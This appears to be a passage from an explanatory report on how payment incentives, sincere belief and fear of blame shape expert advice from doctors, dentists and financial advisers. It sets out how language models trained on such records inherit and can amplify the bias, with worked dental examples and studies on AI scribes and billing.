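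With the basic script, 63.3% of the students left with an antibiotic prescription. When the student said that a sister-in-law worked in a drug store and could get a discount there, the rate fell to 11.7%, a difference of 52 points with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Prescriptions for the stronger and more expensive class of antibiotics fell to zero, and average spending on drugs fell by 63%.

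Other changes to the script had smaller effects. When the student asked whether it was true that people with a simple cold should avoid antibiotics, 43% still got them. When the student gave the doctor a cheap pen at the start, 50% got them. Combining the question with the plan to buy elsewhere lowered the rate to 8%, slightly below the rate for the plan alone.

The students had no insurance, so the two experiments' results for uninsured patients seem to conflict. Lu points out that almost the whole prescription was unnecessary in the antibiotics study, whereas her invented patient needed most of his drugs. She also notes that a student who mentions a discount sounds short of money, which might discourage a doctor from prescribing much. The size of the bill may matter too, since a doctor had less reason to fear that a student would walk away. Drugs for the students' colds cost about 105 yuan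 on average, while Lu's uninsured patients faced bills of 365 yuan for illnesses that would need treatment for years.

Besides changing the doctors' income, mentioning the sister-in-law may have annoyed them or made them lose interest in the visit, which could explain some of the fall in prescriptions. They gave these students less advice about rest and fluids, and none explained how to take the drugs or what side effects to expect. Annoyance or lost interest is less likely to explain Lu's result, because her testers gave a neutral reason for buying elsewhere and doctors in top hospitals are used to patients from distant regions.

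Currie and colleagues criticized an earlier version of Lu's study for using only two testers, one of whom was Lu herself, and for sometimes sending them to the same doctor within a week. Without those repeat visits, they wrote, the results were no longer statistically significant. In the published article, Lu reports that the testers left a week between visits to regular doctors in the same department, and that it made no difference which of the two went. Even so, the study had only 25 visits per group, and the antibiotics study is stronger evidence that pay changes prescriptions. Its published version, *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (2014), limits the conclusion to young and healthy patients like the students.

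### What the Beijing rates imply for the formula

The two experiments provide an estimate of λm, the effect of money in the formula σ(b + λm). When the patient buys elsewhere, m is zero and the doctor prescribes with probability σ(b). For the antibiotics this probability was 11.7%, so b = −2.02. When the patient was to buy at the hospital, the probability was 63.3%, so b + λm = 0.55. Subtracting b gives λm = 2.57.

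Applying the same steps to Lu's insured patients gives b = −0.94 and λm = 1.52. The invented dentist in the running example has a λm of 2, so he or she responds to money about as strongly as the doctors in Beijing did. The estimate for practice owners in Zurich corresponds to a λm of about 1.

These estimates are loose. With sampling error, λm could be from 1.6 to 3.5 for the antibiotics and from 0.3 to 2.7 for Lu's insured patients. The estimates also give only the product of λ and m. Neither study measured the doctor's gain in the same units as the patient's benefit, so we can't separate the size of the gain from how much the doctors cared about it. And b includes other reasons for prescribing, such as habit and error, so it can be higher than the drug's true benefit to the patient.

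For Lu's uninsured patients, λm comes out at zero, though the doctors may still have cared about money. A longer prescription earns the doctor more if the patient buys it but makes a sale less likely, so the expected margin, m, may have been close to zero. m therefore depends on the client as well as on the expert's contract. A company that knows how a doctor is paid but not who paid the patient's bill could still misjudge the bias in that doctor's records.

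### Doctors who sell drugs

Doctors may sell the drugs they prescribe in only some parts of Switzerland. Kaiser and Schmid (2016), in *Does Physician Dispensing Increase Drug Expenditures?*, compared the two groups of doctors and found that drug spending was higher where doctors could sell drugs. Because the regions may also differ in other ways, they gave more weight to doctors who resembled those in the other group, then used a regression to adjust for the remaining differences. This method gives the right answer if either the weighting or the regression is correct, provided that the data include every difference that matters.

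Burkhard, Schmid and Wüthrich put the increase in drug costs at 52% for general practitioners and 56% for specialists. Most of it came from a larger volume of drugs, and little from switching patients to more expensive products. This agrees with *Lead me not into temptation*, which compares Swiss doctors who sell drugs with pharmacists and finds that the cost per dose was only 3% to 5% higher when the doctor sold the drug.

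Müller's *Rents for Pills* studies two large Swiss cities where doctors had recently gained the right to sell drugs. Comparing the same cities before and after the change removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between regions. Drug spending per patient rose by up to 15%, far less than the 52% that Burkhard and colleagues estimate. Part of the increase came from doctors prescribing more packages. If they replaced one large package with several small ones, patients may have paid more without taking more medicine.

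Swiss studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Rosenfluh's *Selbstdispensation Studien als gesundheitspolitisches Instrument* (2016) contrasts two University of Bern studies, which found higher costs when doctors sell drugs, with one by the consultancy Polynomics, which found lower drug costs. Müller's result supports the direction the Bern studies found but suggests that the effect is smaller than their largest estimates.

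Japanese doctors have also been able to profit from the drugs they prescribe. Lu reports that Iizuka, who studied drugs for high blood pressure, estimated that spending would fall by 15% if doctors lost this profit. Gottschalk and colleagues add that the doctors in Iizuka's data responded to the mark-up on each drug but gave up some profit to save their patients money. In the formula, λ was above zero but small enough that the patient's interest also counted.

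None of these spending studies can show how many of the extra drugs were unneeded. Some patients with high blood pressure get too little medication, and a doctor who earns money by prescribing may treat more of them. Similarly, the paid dentist in the running example missed fewer patients who needed a filling. A 15% increase in spending could be mostly waste or include a good deal of useful treatment, and insurance claims don't distinguish between the two.

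### Fees for visits, procedures and referrals

In the Zurich study, the standard charge for the check-up itself was 21 points on the official Swiss scale, and about half of the dentists billed exactly that. But in 27 of the 180 visits, or 15%, the bill included diagnostic items that the reference dentists judged unnecessary, such as a special charge for explaining routine treatment. The dentists did spend longer on those visits, 25 minutes on average compared with 19 for the others. These extra charges were twice as common when the patient mentioned the online advice service, perhaps because dentists felt they had more to explain.

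For procedures, most of the evidence comes from changes in fees or demand. Gottschalk and colleagues cite Clemens and Gottlieb, who found that when Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, changed its fees by different amounts in different areas, doctors supplied more care where fees rose more. They also cite Gruber and Owings, who found that when American birth rates fell in the 1970s, obstetricians made up part of the lost income by performing more caesarean sections, which paid better than normal deliveries. Both studies show that doctors respond to money, but they don't establish how much of the extra care was unneeded.

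Fees also seem to have more influence when patients pay a smaller share of the cost. *Physicians as Persuaders* finds in Chinese insurance claims that doctors' response to higher service fees depended on the patient's share of the bill. Lu found a similar pattern for drugs. Taking away one source of profit can push doctors towards another. VoxChina's *Physician-Induced Demand* reports that after some Chinese hospitals lost their mark-up on drugs, their drug spending fell by 47% relative to other hospitals, while their spending on other services rose by 32%.

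The Beijing experiments also bear on referrals. The doctors didn't sell drugs themselves, but they gained by sending patients to their own hospital's pharmacy and gained nothing if the patient used a different one. An expert who earns a commission for each client sent to a clinic or laboratory is in much the same position. The fall in antibiotic prescriptions from 63% to 12% therefore suggests that payment for referrals can create demand for the service itself, as well as steer clients towards the seller who pays. It is uncertain how far this applies to scans or surgery, because an unneeded course of antibiotics is cheap and seldom does obvious harm to the patient.

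### Unneeded advice and the part caused by pay

Experts may often give unneeded advice even when pay has little effect on what they recommend. Gottschalk and colleagues describe an audit in India by Das and colleagues, in which 70% of health care providers gave an unnecessary treatment. The rate was high in both public and private practice. If better-informed providers would have treated these patients differently at the same pay, most of the 70% is error rather than incentive bias. In Beijing, by contrast, most of the unneeded antibiotics disappeared when doctors didn't gain from prescribing them.

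The table below shows the two quantities separately. The third column gives the rate among comparable experts with little or nothing to gain, where available. Subtracting this rate from the one in the second column gives the estimate of incentive bias. For Zurich, the second column gives the estimated rate for practice owners, because the 28% for the whole sample includes dentists on fixed incomes.

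| Study | Unneeded advice when the expert gains | Unneeded advice without the gain | Part caused by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottschalk and colleagues: fillings, Zurich | About 30% of practice owners | About 14% of other dentists | About 16 points, but possibly zero |
| Balafoutas and colleagues: taxis, Athens | 8% of distance; wrong tariff in 11% of rides | Not measured | Unknown |
| Kerschbamer and colleagues: computer repair, Austria | Bills over 80% higher with insurance | Not measured | Unknown |
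| Lu: triglyceride drugs, insured patients, Beijing | 64% | 28% | 36 points |
| Lu: triglyceride drugs, uninsured patients, Beijing | 40% | 40% | None detected |
| Currie and colleagues: antibiotics, Beijing | 63% | 12% | 52 points |
| Burkhard and colleagues: doctors selling drugs, Switzerland | Need unknown | Need unknown | Drug costs 52% to 56% higher |
| Müller: doctors selling drugs, two Swiss cities | Need unknown | Need unknown | Drug spending up to 15% higher |
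| Iizuka, as reported by Lu: blood pressure drugs, Japan | Need unknown | Need unknown | Spending 15% lower without the profit |

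## Whether pay, belief or fear of blame drives the excess

A dentist who recommends a needless filling may want the fee, may sincerely believe the tooth needs it, or may fear a complaint if the decay spreads. The filling is the same in each case, but the cause matters when a model learns from the dentist. Advice driven by the fee changes when the dentist is paid differently. A sincere mistake appears in the records of both salaried and fee-earning dentists, and dentists who make it will repeat it when an AI company hires them to grade answers.

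In the running example, suppose three dentists each earn a fee per filling and recommend fillings to 73% of the patients who don't need one. Dentist A responds to the fee, which adds 2 points to the case for drilling, as before. Dentist B ignores money but overestimates the benefit of every filling by 2 points. Dentist C ignores money and judges teeth as accurately as any salaried colleague, but worries about complaints, which adds 2 points to the case for drilling.

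| Chance of recommending an unneeded filling | Earning a fee per filling | On a salary | Grading answers at an hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist A responds to the fee | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| Dentist B overrates fillings | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Dentist C fears complaints | 73% | 73% | 27% |

The grading figures rest on the assumption that dentists forget about both fees and complaints when they have no patient in the chair. In records from fee-earning practices, the three dentists look identical. Records from salaried practices would distinguish A from the other two, but B and C would still look the same. B would make the same mistake under any contract, so finding it takes outside evidence about the teeth, such as the opinions of the four reference dentists in Zurich.

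### Advisers who earn commission

Researchers disagree most sharply about motive and belief in the case of financial advice. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors with different portfolios to advisers. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that benefits advisers financially, such as chasing funds that have recently done well. Others went against advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of index funds, which track the market and charge very little. The advisers encouraged the auditors to chase returns. They also pushed actively managed funds, where a manager picks the investments for a higher fee, even on auditors who already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio.

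A conflict of interest would explain this advice, but so would a sincere belief that good managers beat the market. The audit can't separate the two explanations, because the recommendation that paid the adviser was also the one someone with that belief would make.

Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied sales of whole life insurance in India, a product that is harder to defend. Term life insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance adds a savings plan. They calculated that a term policy combined with a savings account can provide over six times as much value as a whole life policy. But whole life policies earn the agent more. At one insurer, first-year commission was capped at 35% of the premium for whole life and 25% for term, and whole life premiums were also much larger.

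According to IFMR LEAD, the auditors made 823 visits in two cities. In the experiment on the quality of advice, when term insurance suited the customer best, only 5% of agents recommended it alone, and 74% recommended whole life alone. One agent told an auditor that term insurance was "not for women", which could have been a lie or ignorance. A follow-up survey of agents suggested that both commissions and limited product knowledge influenced their advice.

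Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain by ignorance. From July 2010, the Indian regulator required agents to disclose their commission on one type of policy, which invests the customer's savings in shares. Anagol and colleagues had auditors ask about these policies before and after the change. Agents had recommended them in 80% to 90% of visits, and the rate fell immediately to between 40% and 65%. The agents switched mainly to whole life policies, which paid high commissions they still did not have to disclose, and did not recommend term insurance more often. An agent who sincerely thought the share-based policy was best had little reason to stop recommending it when the rule took effect. Agents of the state insurer made up more of the later visits, but the estimated fall is still 19 percentage points after adjusting for this and other differences.

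Competition also changed the advice. Some auditors needed term insurance but mentioned hearing that whole life was good. Agents were 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when the auditor said this came from another agent rather than a friend. So at least some agents knew about the better product and held it back when they saw no competitor. But all these agents worked on commission, so the 5% figure doesn't show how they would have advised without commission.

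### What advisers buy for themselves

An adviser who knows that a fund is bad should avoid it in their own account. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, applied this idea to data from two Canadian firms with more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients. The firms' records included most of the advisers' personal investments.

The advisers invested much as they told their clients to. The funds advisers held charged an average of 2.44% a year, compared with 2.35% for their clients' funds. Both groups trailed market benchmarks by about 3% a year after fees, even when the commissions advisers earned on their own purchases were added to their returns. In the 2018 version of the paper, advisers kept only 1.2% of their money in passive funds.

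Linnainmaa and colleagues found three reasons to doubt that advisers bought these funds as a sales tactic, to show clients that they followed their own advice. More than 400 advisers left the industry during the study, and those who kept their accounts went on buying funds that were as expensive as before, compared with others of the same type. Advisers with the most personal money at stake, relative to their clients' money, invested more like their clients, though the tactic would have cost them the most. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, because the funds they bought only for themselves were even worse.

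Clients might also choose advisers who already share their tastes. To check, the researchers followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or left. Before the switch, about 1% of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by the future adviser, and afterwards the share more than quadrupled. The advisers were passing on their own mistakes, and a model trained on their recommendations would learn them too.

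This is good evidence that many of the advisers were sincere, but it doesn't rule out an effect of pay. An earlier version, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), reports that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves. It attributes most of the differences in what advisers earned to differences in their beliefs. However, if commissions pushed every adviser equally towards expensive funds, comparing advisers would not reveal that effect.

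Other experts do treat themselves better than their clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Levitt and Syverson, who found that estate agents keep their own homes on the market longer than their clients' and sell them for more. They also cite work showing that pharmacists and chefs tend to buy the cheaper shop brand. So the Canadian result doesn't generalize to every profession. It may still be compatible with the Indian result, because many people who earn no commission believe in active management, but few informed buyers would pay several times as much for the same life cover.

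The two accounts imply different effects for bans on commissions, such as those in Australia and the United Kingdom. If advisers recommend expensive funds because they believe in them, a ban will change their advice less than regulators hope, and records made after the ban will contain much of the old error.

### Doctors as patients

Doctors are harder to mislead when they are the patients. Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, used birth records from California and Texas to compare mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who weren't. The doctors were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean section. About a quarter of that gap arose because the two groups went to different hospitals or obstetricians, leaving a gap of about 7% or 8% between comparable patients in comparable care. The doctors and their babies were also healthier after the birth, so they don't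 seem to have missed operations they needed.

This gap alone doesn't establish the obstetrician's motive, because one who sincerely recommends the operation to everyone could meet more resistance from mothers who are doctors. Johnson and Rehavi therefore also compared hospitals. Some belonged to health maintenance organisations, insurers that run their own hospitals and gain nothing from an extra operation. The Incidental Economist's *Physician-mothers have lower C-section rates* explains that mothers without medical training had much higher caesarean rates in hospitals with a financial incentive to operate. Mothers who were doctors had the same rate in both kinds of hospital, after adjusting for risk.

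Obstetricians' mistaken beliefs about caesareans shouldn't depend on who owns the hospital, unless those who favour the operation avoid working for insurers. Johnson and Rehavi's result therefore supports pay as a cause, at least for patients who can't judge the advice.

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on well-informed patients as mixed. They list Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) among the studies that report only limited effects. That group also includes Artmann and colleagues, who studied patients with relatives in medicine. By contrast, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a 1993 study by Domenighetti and colleagues in which people with a doctor in the family were much less likely to have surgery.

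A small difference in the care that doctors and other patients receive has at least two possible explanations. The treating doctor may have had little to gain from either group. Or the doctors who are patients may share the treating doctor's mistaken belief, in which case their knowledge doesn't protect them. The second explanation resembles the case of the Canadian advisers. It would also be a problem for a company that hires doctors to correct a model trained on other doctors' records, because the hired doctors might share the belief.

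### When the profit on a treatment changes

Comparing the same hospitals or doctors before and after a change in pay better isolates the effect of pay, because beliefs and legal risks should stay roughly the same. China, for example, removed the mark-up that hospitals earned on drugs, usually 15%. VoxChina reports that drug spending in hospitals that lost the mark-up fell by 47% relative to other hospitals.

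Part of that fall comes from the lower price alone. If a hospital charged 115 yuan for a drug that cost it 100, and now charges 100, spending falls by 13% even if doctors prescribe as before. For the total fall to reach 47%, spending at wholesale prices must fall by a further 39%, so doctors must have prescribed fewer drugs or cheaper ones. Neither sincere belief in the drugs nor fear of blame for withholding them would produce a change of this size just when the profit disappeared.

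Spending on other services rose by 32% over the same comparison. Tests may well explain some of the rise, because the hospital still earned money from them. If a hospital had earned half its income from drugs and half from other services, the two changes together would have cut its patients' bills by only about 7%. Some of the rise could have innocent causes, such as higher official fees for services or doctors diagnosing more carefully before prescribing.

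The reform made prescriptions better training data, because those written afterwards reflect a smaller margin on drugs. That margin was not necessarily zero, since some doctors also took payments from drug companies. Test orders from the same hospitals may have moved further from the patient's interest, which would make them worse training data than before.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a similar response in the United States, where Baker studied doctors outside radiology who bought their own MRI scanners between 1999 and 2005 and could then bill Medicare for the scans. They ordered many more scans after the purchase. However, the doctors chose when to buy, and those who already expected to order more scans had more reason to own a scanner.

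### Fear of blame

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor orders mainly to avoid blame. An obstetrician who operates early is less likely to be accused of waiting too long, and a dentist who fills a tooth that might be decayed won't be accused of missing decay. Treating too little often brings more blame than treating too much. A patient harmed by delay may sue, but a patient who had a needless filling seldom finds out.

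Fear of blame adds a term f to the dentist's total, which becomes b + λm + f. A salary reduces m to zero but leaves f in place. Under fee-for-service, pay and fear of blame both encourage extra tests, because a test earns money and protects against blame. Under capitation, fear still encourages extra tests but pay discourages them, so a record that looks balanced may contain two distortions that happen to cancel for the average patient.

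The Beijing experiments rule out fear as the explanation for most of the unneeded antibiotics. A doctor who worries about leaving an infection untreated would worry wherever the patient buys the drugs, yet most of the prescriptions disappeared when the patient planned to buy elsewhere. Fear could still explain some of the remaining prescriptions, and some of the triglyceride drugs prescribed by doctors who had nothing to gain.

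The evidence from caesareans supports the same conclusion. Doctors in both kinds of hospital risk a lawsuit over a difficult birth, so fear alone would not make the caesarean rate depend on ownership, though an insurer that employs its doctors might shield them from some of the risk. In Zurich, dentists who feared complaints would presumably have recommended more fillings when the man wore an expensive suit than when he dressed as a student, but they recommended fewer.

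None of these studies changed a doctor's exposure to blame while holding pay fixed, so they can put limits on how much of the excess defensive medicine explains but can't measure it. A direct test would compare the care that doctors on the same contract give to patients who can sue and to similar patients who can't.

Fear can also reduce treatment. A doctor may avoid a risky drug or refuse a difficult patient, and Chen and colleagues suggest that AI developers' own liability concerns make a chatbot cautious about drugs but quick to recommend tests. The sign of f therefore depends on which mistake is easier to blame on the adviser. A model that copies the doctor's caution copies a response to the doctor's legal risks, which may be quite different from those of the company running the model.

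### How pay turns into belief

Money can affect experts' decisions without their noticing. Johnson told Texas Public Radio (2013) that obstetricians were probably unaware of how financial incentives seemed to influence their decisions. An obstetrician at a hospital that profits from surgery might sincerely judge a slow labour to be more dangerous than they would elsewhere. The doctor's sincerity is a poor guide to whether their judgment changes with pay, which is what matters for a learner.

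Pay can also shape beliefs, for example through training, and those beliefs can persist when pay changes. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by Beck and colleagues in which professional car mechanics were significantly more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary repairs. The mechanics may have been applying rules of thumb from their training. If garages profit from parts and therefore teach apprentices to replace any doubtful one, a mechanic can learn the habit without ever thinking about the profit.

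Pay can also raise the rate of unneeded treatment through selection, even if no dentist responds to the fee. Suppose half of all new dentists are cautious and recommend an unneeded filling 27% of the time, while the other half are keen and do so 73% of the time. Salaried clinics keep an even mix, so their rate is 50%. In practices paid by fee, cautious dentists earn less and many leave, until 80% of those who remain are keen and the rate is 64%. Pay has created the 14-point gap, but moving any one dentist to a salary would not change how often that dentist recommends unneeded fillings.

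The Canadian advisers' working conditions could have produced this kind of selection. They were franchisees paid only by commission, and they had to attract enough clients to stay in business. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that some people become advisers partly because they believe in active management. The firms' training seems less important, because advisers' habits barely changed when they entered the profession or during their careers.

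However, the advisers who could be observed before they took the job had been clients of the same firms. They may have learned to favour expensive funds from an adviser who earned commission on them. Local custom could also have led them to favour these funds. Index funds made up only 1.5% of the Canadian fund market, compared with 9% in the United States, and their share of the advisers' own portfolios was close to the Canadian figure. Most large Canadian fund companies with few index fund customers had little reason to advertise these cheaper funds.

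Payment doesn't always make beliefs worse. Anagol and colleagues cite theoretical work by Inderst and Ottaviani in which product makers pay commissions so that advisers will learn which product suits which customer. An adviser with no stake in the sale might be neutral but less informed.

If pay causes an error by any of these routes, the error counts as inherited incentive bias, whatever the experts now believe. The 14-point gap in the selection example is one such error. But if a company hired the fee-earning dentists at an hourly rate to grade its model's answers, it would get the same advice as before.

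### How much each cause explains

The Beijing experiments give the best estimates of the immediate effect of pay. Pay accounts for about four-fifths of the unneeded antibiotics and just over half of the unneeded triglyceride drugs prescribed to insured patients, but none of those prescribed to uninsured patients. These shares differ too much to support a single figure for experts in general.

The evidence that belief drives the excess is strongest for the Canadian advisers, whose own funds were slightly more expensive than their clients'. They don't appear to have saved the worst products for other people, but commissions may still have contributed to the high fees. Both commissions and ignorance led to bad advice in the Indian insurance market, but we can't tell from the available figures how much was due to each.

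None of these settings separates the effect of fear of blame from those of belief and habit. Together, the three account for whatever excess remained when the expert had nothing to gain.

Pay may also explain some of that remainder. The Beijing testers removed the doctor's gain for a single visit, after years in which the hospital's income had depended on prescriptions. If those years had raised doctors' opinion of the drugs, the experiments would measure that effect of pay as belief. The measured shares would then understate pay's effect on the records, but would still give a fair idea of how much the same doctors' advice would change if they now had nothing to gain.

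## What a model absorbs when it copies expert advice

A model trained on records that omit how the experts were paid learns to recommend a treatment about as often as the experts did on average across all their contracts.

Suppose the software company has 200 records of adults with early decay who don't need a filling. Dentists who earn a fee per filling wrote 100 of the records and recommended a filling in 73. Salaried dentists wrote the other 100 and recommended a filling in 27. Nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups of dentists, so the model has to give one probability, q, of recommending a filling for every such patient.

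During training, the model incurs a penalty of −log q for each record in which the dentist recommended a filling, and −log(1 − q) for each one in which the dentist advised waiting. If a share p of the records recommend a filling, the average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest when q = p, which here is 100 out of 200, or 50%. A model that gave the salaried dentists' rate of 27% would be a better adviser, but its average penalty would be 0.81 instead of 0.69, so training moves it towards 50%.

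Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the general result. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, imitation converges to the average of the experts' probabilities. Their proof assumes that every expert sees the same mix of cases. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop this assumption and weight each expert by the chance that a given case came from that expert. Applied to pay, the model's probability of recommending a treatment becomes

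Σ w(s) σ(b + λm(s)),

where m(s) is the margin under payment scheme s, and w(s) is that scheme's share of the records of similar cases. In the example, half the records come from paid dentists and the fee raises their rate by 46 points, so the model inherits a bias of 23 points.

A payment scheme's share of the records can differ from its share of the dentists. A dentist who earns a fee for each visit might see patients every three months, while a salaried colleague sees them once a year. The fee-earning dentist would then supply four-fifths of the records, and the model would recommend the unneeded filling 64% of the time. A fee for examinations can therefore increase the bias that comes from a fee for fillings.

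The weights also depend on how the user phrases the question. If a billing code or the name of a clinic suggests a fee-paying practice, the model's answer can move towards the rate in those practices, even though the contract appears in none of the records. Weisenthal cites evidence that a chatbot's medical recommendations change when the person asking is an insurance agent instead of a clinician.

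### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Averaging evens out differences between experts. Suppose one salaried dentist rates every filling a point too favourably and another rates every filling a point too harshly. The first recommends the unneeded filling 50% of the time and the second 12%. The average is 31%, close to the 27% of a dentist who leans neither way. If both dentists then earn a fee worth two points, their rates rise to 88% and 50%, and the average rises to 69%. Averaging their advice doesn't remove the fee's effect because the fee pushes both dentists in the same direction.

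Averaging doesn't remove random mistakes either if the model samples its answers, picking each one in proportion to its probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't outperform the best expert it copies. If half the patients need a filling, the salaried dentists in the running example are right 81% of the time, the paid dentists 63% and the model 72%.

A model can outperform the experts it copies if it always gives its most likely answer, which is in effect a majority vote among them. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300. When the models almost always chose the most likely move, they played at about 1500. Weak players blunder at different moments, so the most common move in a position is often sound. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which the researchers link to its less varied data.

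Abreu and colleagues found a larger gain with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered correctly more than 80% of the time, because the false beliefs were scattered over many answers. A dentist choosing between filling and waiting can be wrong in only one way, so a majority vote works only if most of the dentists are right. The vote corrects the 27% of salaried dentists who are wrong about the unneeded filling, but 73% of paid dentists are wrong about it, so a vote among them always gives the wrong answer.

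Abreu and colleagues accept that real people often share misconceptions, but show that a model can still surpass its sources if people write most about the subjects they know best. With two experts, each has to supply more of the data on the cases where their answers are better. Fee-for-service can produce the opposite pattern. In the example of the three-monthly visits, the dentist who supplies most of the records also gives worse advice about unneeded fillings.

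### When the model always gives the commonest answer

Suppose experts overtreat in 20% of one kind of case and 60% of another. The table shows what a model trained on records of these cases would do under different settings. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its more likely answers. At 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most likely answer.

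| Share of patients overtreated | First kind of case | Second kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 60% |
| Model that samples (temperature 1) | 20% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 6% | 69% |
| Model that always gives the commonest answer | 0% | 100% |

Whether total overtreatment rises depends on the mix of cases. If the two kinds are equally common, always giving the most common answer for each kind raises the overall rate from 40% to 50%. If three-quarters of cases are of the first kind, doing so lowers the rate from 30% to 25%, but every patient with the second kind of case gets the unneeded treatment.

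The amount of overtreatment caused by pay changes even more sharply. Suppose the same experts would have overtreated in 10% and 40% of cases if they had nothing to gain. A model that samples inherits 10 points of bias in the first kind of case and 20 in the second. A model that always gives the most common answer inherits none in the first and 100 points in the second, because pay made overtreatment the majority choice there. In the running example, an equal mix of paid and salaried dentists produces an exact tie between recommending a filling and not recommending one. One more recommended filling in the records would lead this second model to recommend a filling to every such patient.

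The problem can arise even when the training data include results. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, models a recruiter who usually favours the weaker of two candidates but sometimes picks the stronger one on a whim. An algorithm learns from records of who passed the interview. If the recruiter always picks the weaker candidate, the algorithm copies the bias exactly, and it fits past decisions so well that the usual accuracy tests don't reveal the bias.

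If the recruiter does vary, the result depends on how often they pick the stronger candidate. Suppose the stronger candidate passes 80% of interviews and the weaker one 40%. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate in 40 of 100 cases, 32 strong candidates and 24 weak ones pass, so the algorithm learns to pick the stronger candidate every time. If the recruiter picks the stronger candidate in only 25 cases, 20 strong candidates and 30 weak ones pass. The algorithm then always picks the weaker candidate, which is worse than what the recruiter did.

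In Cowgill's field experiment at a company hiring software engineers, the algorithm picked better candidates than the human screeners did. Candidates picked only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than those the screeners had also picked. But interviews can reveal a weak candidate, while a company that judged fillings by whether the patient later had a toothache would count most needless fillings as successes.

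### Evidence from preventive care

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 137 primary-care physicians who had answered a survey in 2017. The survey described two patients who smoked and had obesity and high blood pressure, among other risks. It asked which preventive services the physician would discuss in a 40-minute visit, and which in a short visit with five minutes for prevention. Each model answered the survey as 137 invented physicians, whose ages, sexes and experience were distributed like those of the real physicians.

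The models ranked the services in much the same order as the physicians, with an average rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. They matched the physicians 94% of the time on services that nearly all or almost none of the physicians would have discussed, but only 21% of the time on services that divided the physicians. The physicians were divided, for example, on advice about diet, exercise and weight in short visits, which about 38% of them prioritized, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

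Most physicians left out the lifestyle advice and nearly all the simulated ones did, which is the pattern that a shift towards the most common answer would produce. The models' answers also varied less than the physicians'. Avnat and colleagues kept each company's default settings, so they didn't cause the narrowing by lowering the temperature. Later training to please human judges, which the next section covers, might have contributed, as might medical texts that emphasise drugs and screening.

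The narrowing had some benefits, since several models chose services that would add more years of life per item than the physicians' choices. But lifestyle counselling also has a high expected benefit, and physicians already neglected it.

Avnat and colleagues did not measure how doctors were paid. A doctor paid per visit has a reason to skip advice that takes time, but a salaried doctor with five minutes left may skip it too. The study is therefore evidence that models can exaggerate a common omission, whatever its cause. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

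### How records automate moral hazard

A company might try to avoid copying paid advice by training a model to predict disease instead of treatment. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) explain why this may fail. Health data measure both the patient's characteristics and the outcome imperfectly, so an algorithm trained on this data can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment. In their later paper, *Are We Over-Testing?*, moral hazard arises when doctors gain revenue or protection by doing more.

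In the dental example, the company would need to know which teeth had decay that required treatment, but it has no independent examination, so it uses the dentist's diagnosis. A dentist who fills a tooth also records a reason for filling it, so of the 100 patients who saw a paid dentist and didn't need a filling, 73 have a diagnosis on file that justifies one. A model trained on the pooled records would estimate a 50% chance of treatable decay for patients who have none. Patients may trust this figure more than a recommendation, because it looks like a fact about the tooth.

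Pay can also distort the model's inputs. Patients who visit frequently have more X-rays and recorded findings, so their records make them look sicker than equally healthy people who stay at home.

Retraining could increase the error. Suppose salaried dentists start following the model and recommend the unneeded filling 50% of the time, while paid dentists continue at 73%. The next model, trained on an equal mix of their new records, would recommend it 62% of the time. If the salaried dentists then followed that model, the one after it would recommend the filling 67% of the time.

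Billing shapes many of the records that companies would use for such training. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* notes that the software behind these records was originally designed for billing, scheduling and clinical notes, not for research. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* warns of "billing pollution" in American diagnosis codes, where doctors or hospitals exaggerate secondary diagnoses to justify expensive procedures or increase their payment.

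### AI scribes and the billing record

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, may change the record further. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, studied 1,565 physicians and nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025. The 698 physicians who adopted a scribe billed 5.8% more relative value units per week than those who didn't. Medicare uses these units to price a doctor's work, and the increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician.

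The adopters also saw 2.8% more patients, which leaves an increase of about 3% in the units billed per visit. They may have done more for each patient, or the scribe may have helped them bill for work they were already doing. A. Jay Holmgren, who led the study, emphasised that it doesn't settle which. Insurers didn't reject a larger share of their claims, but an insurer can accept a claim without knowing whether the patient needed the service. The physicians had chosen to adopt the scribes early, and all worked for one health system.

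*AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Peterson Health Technology Institute in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider each month. Over a year, that is about four times the UCSF estimate.

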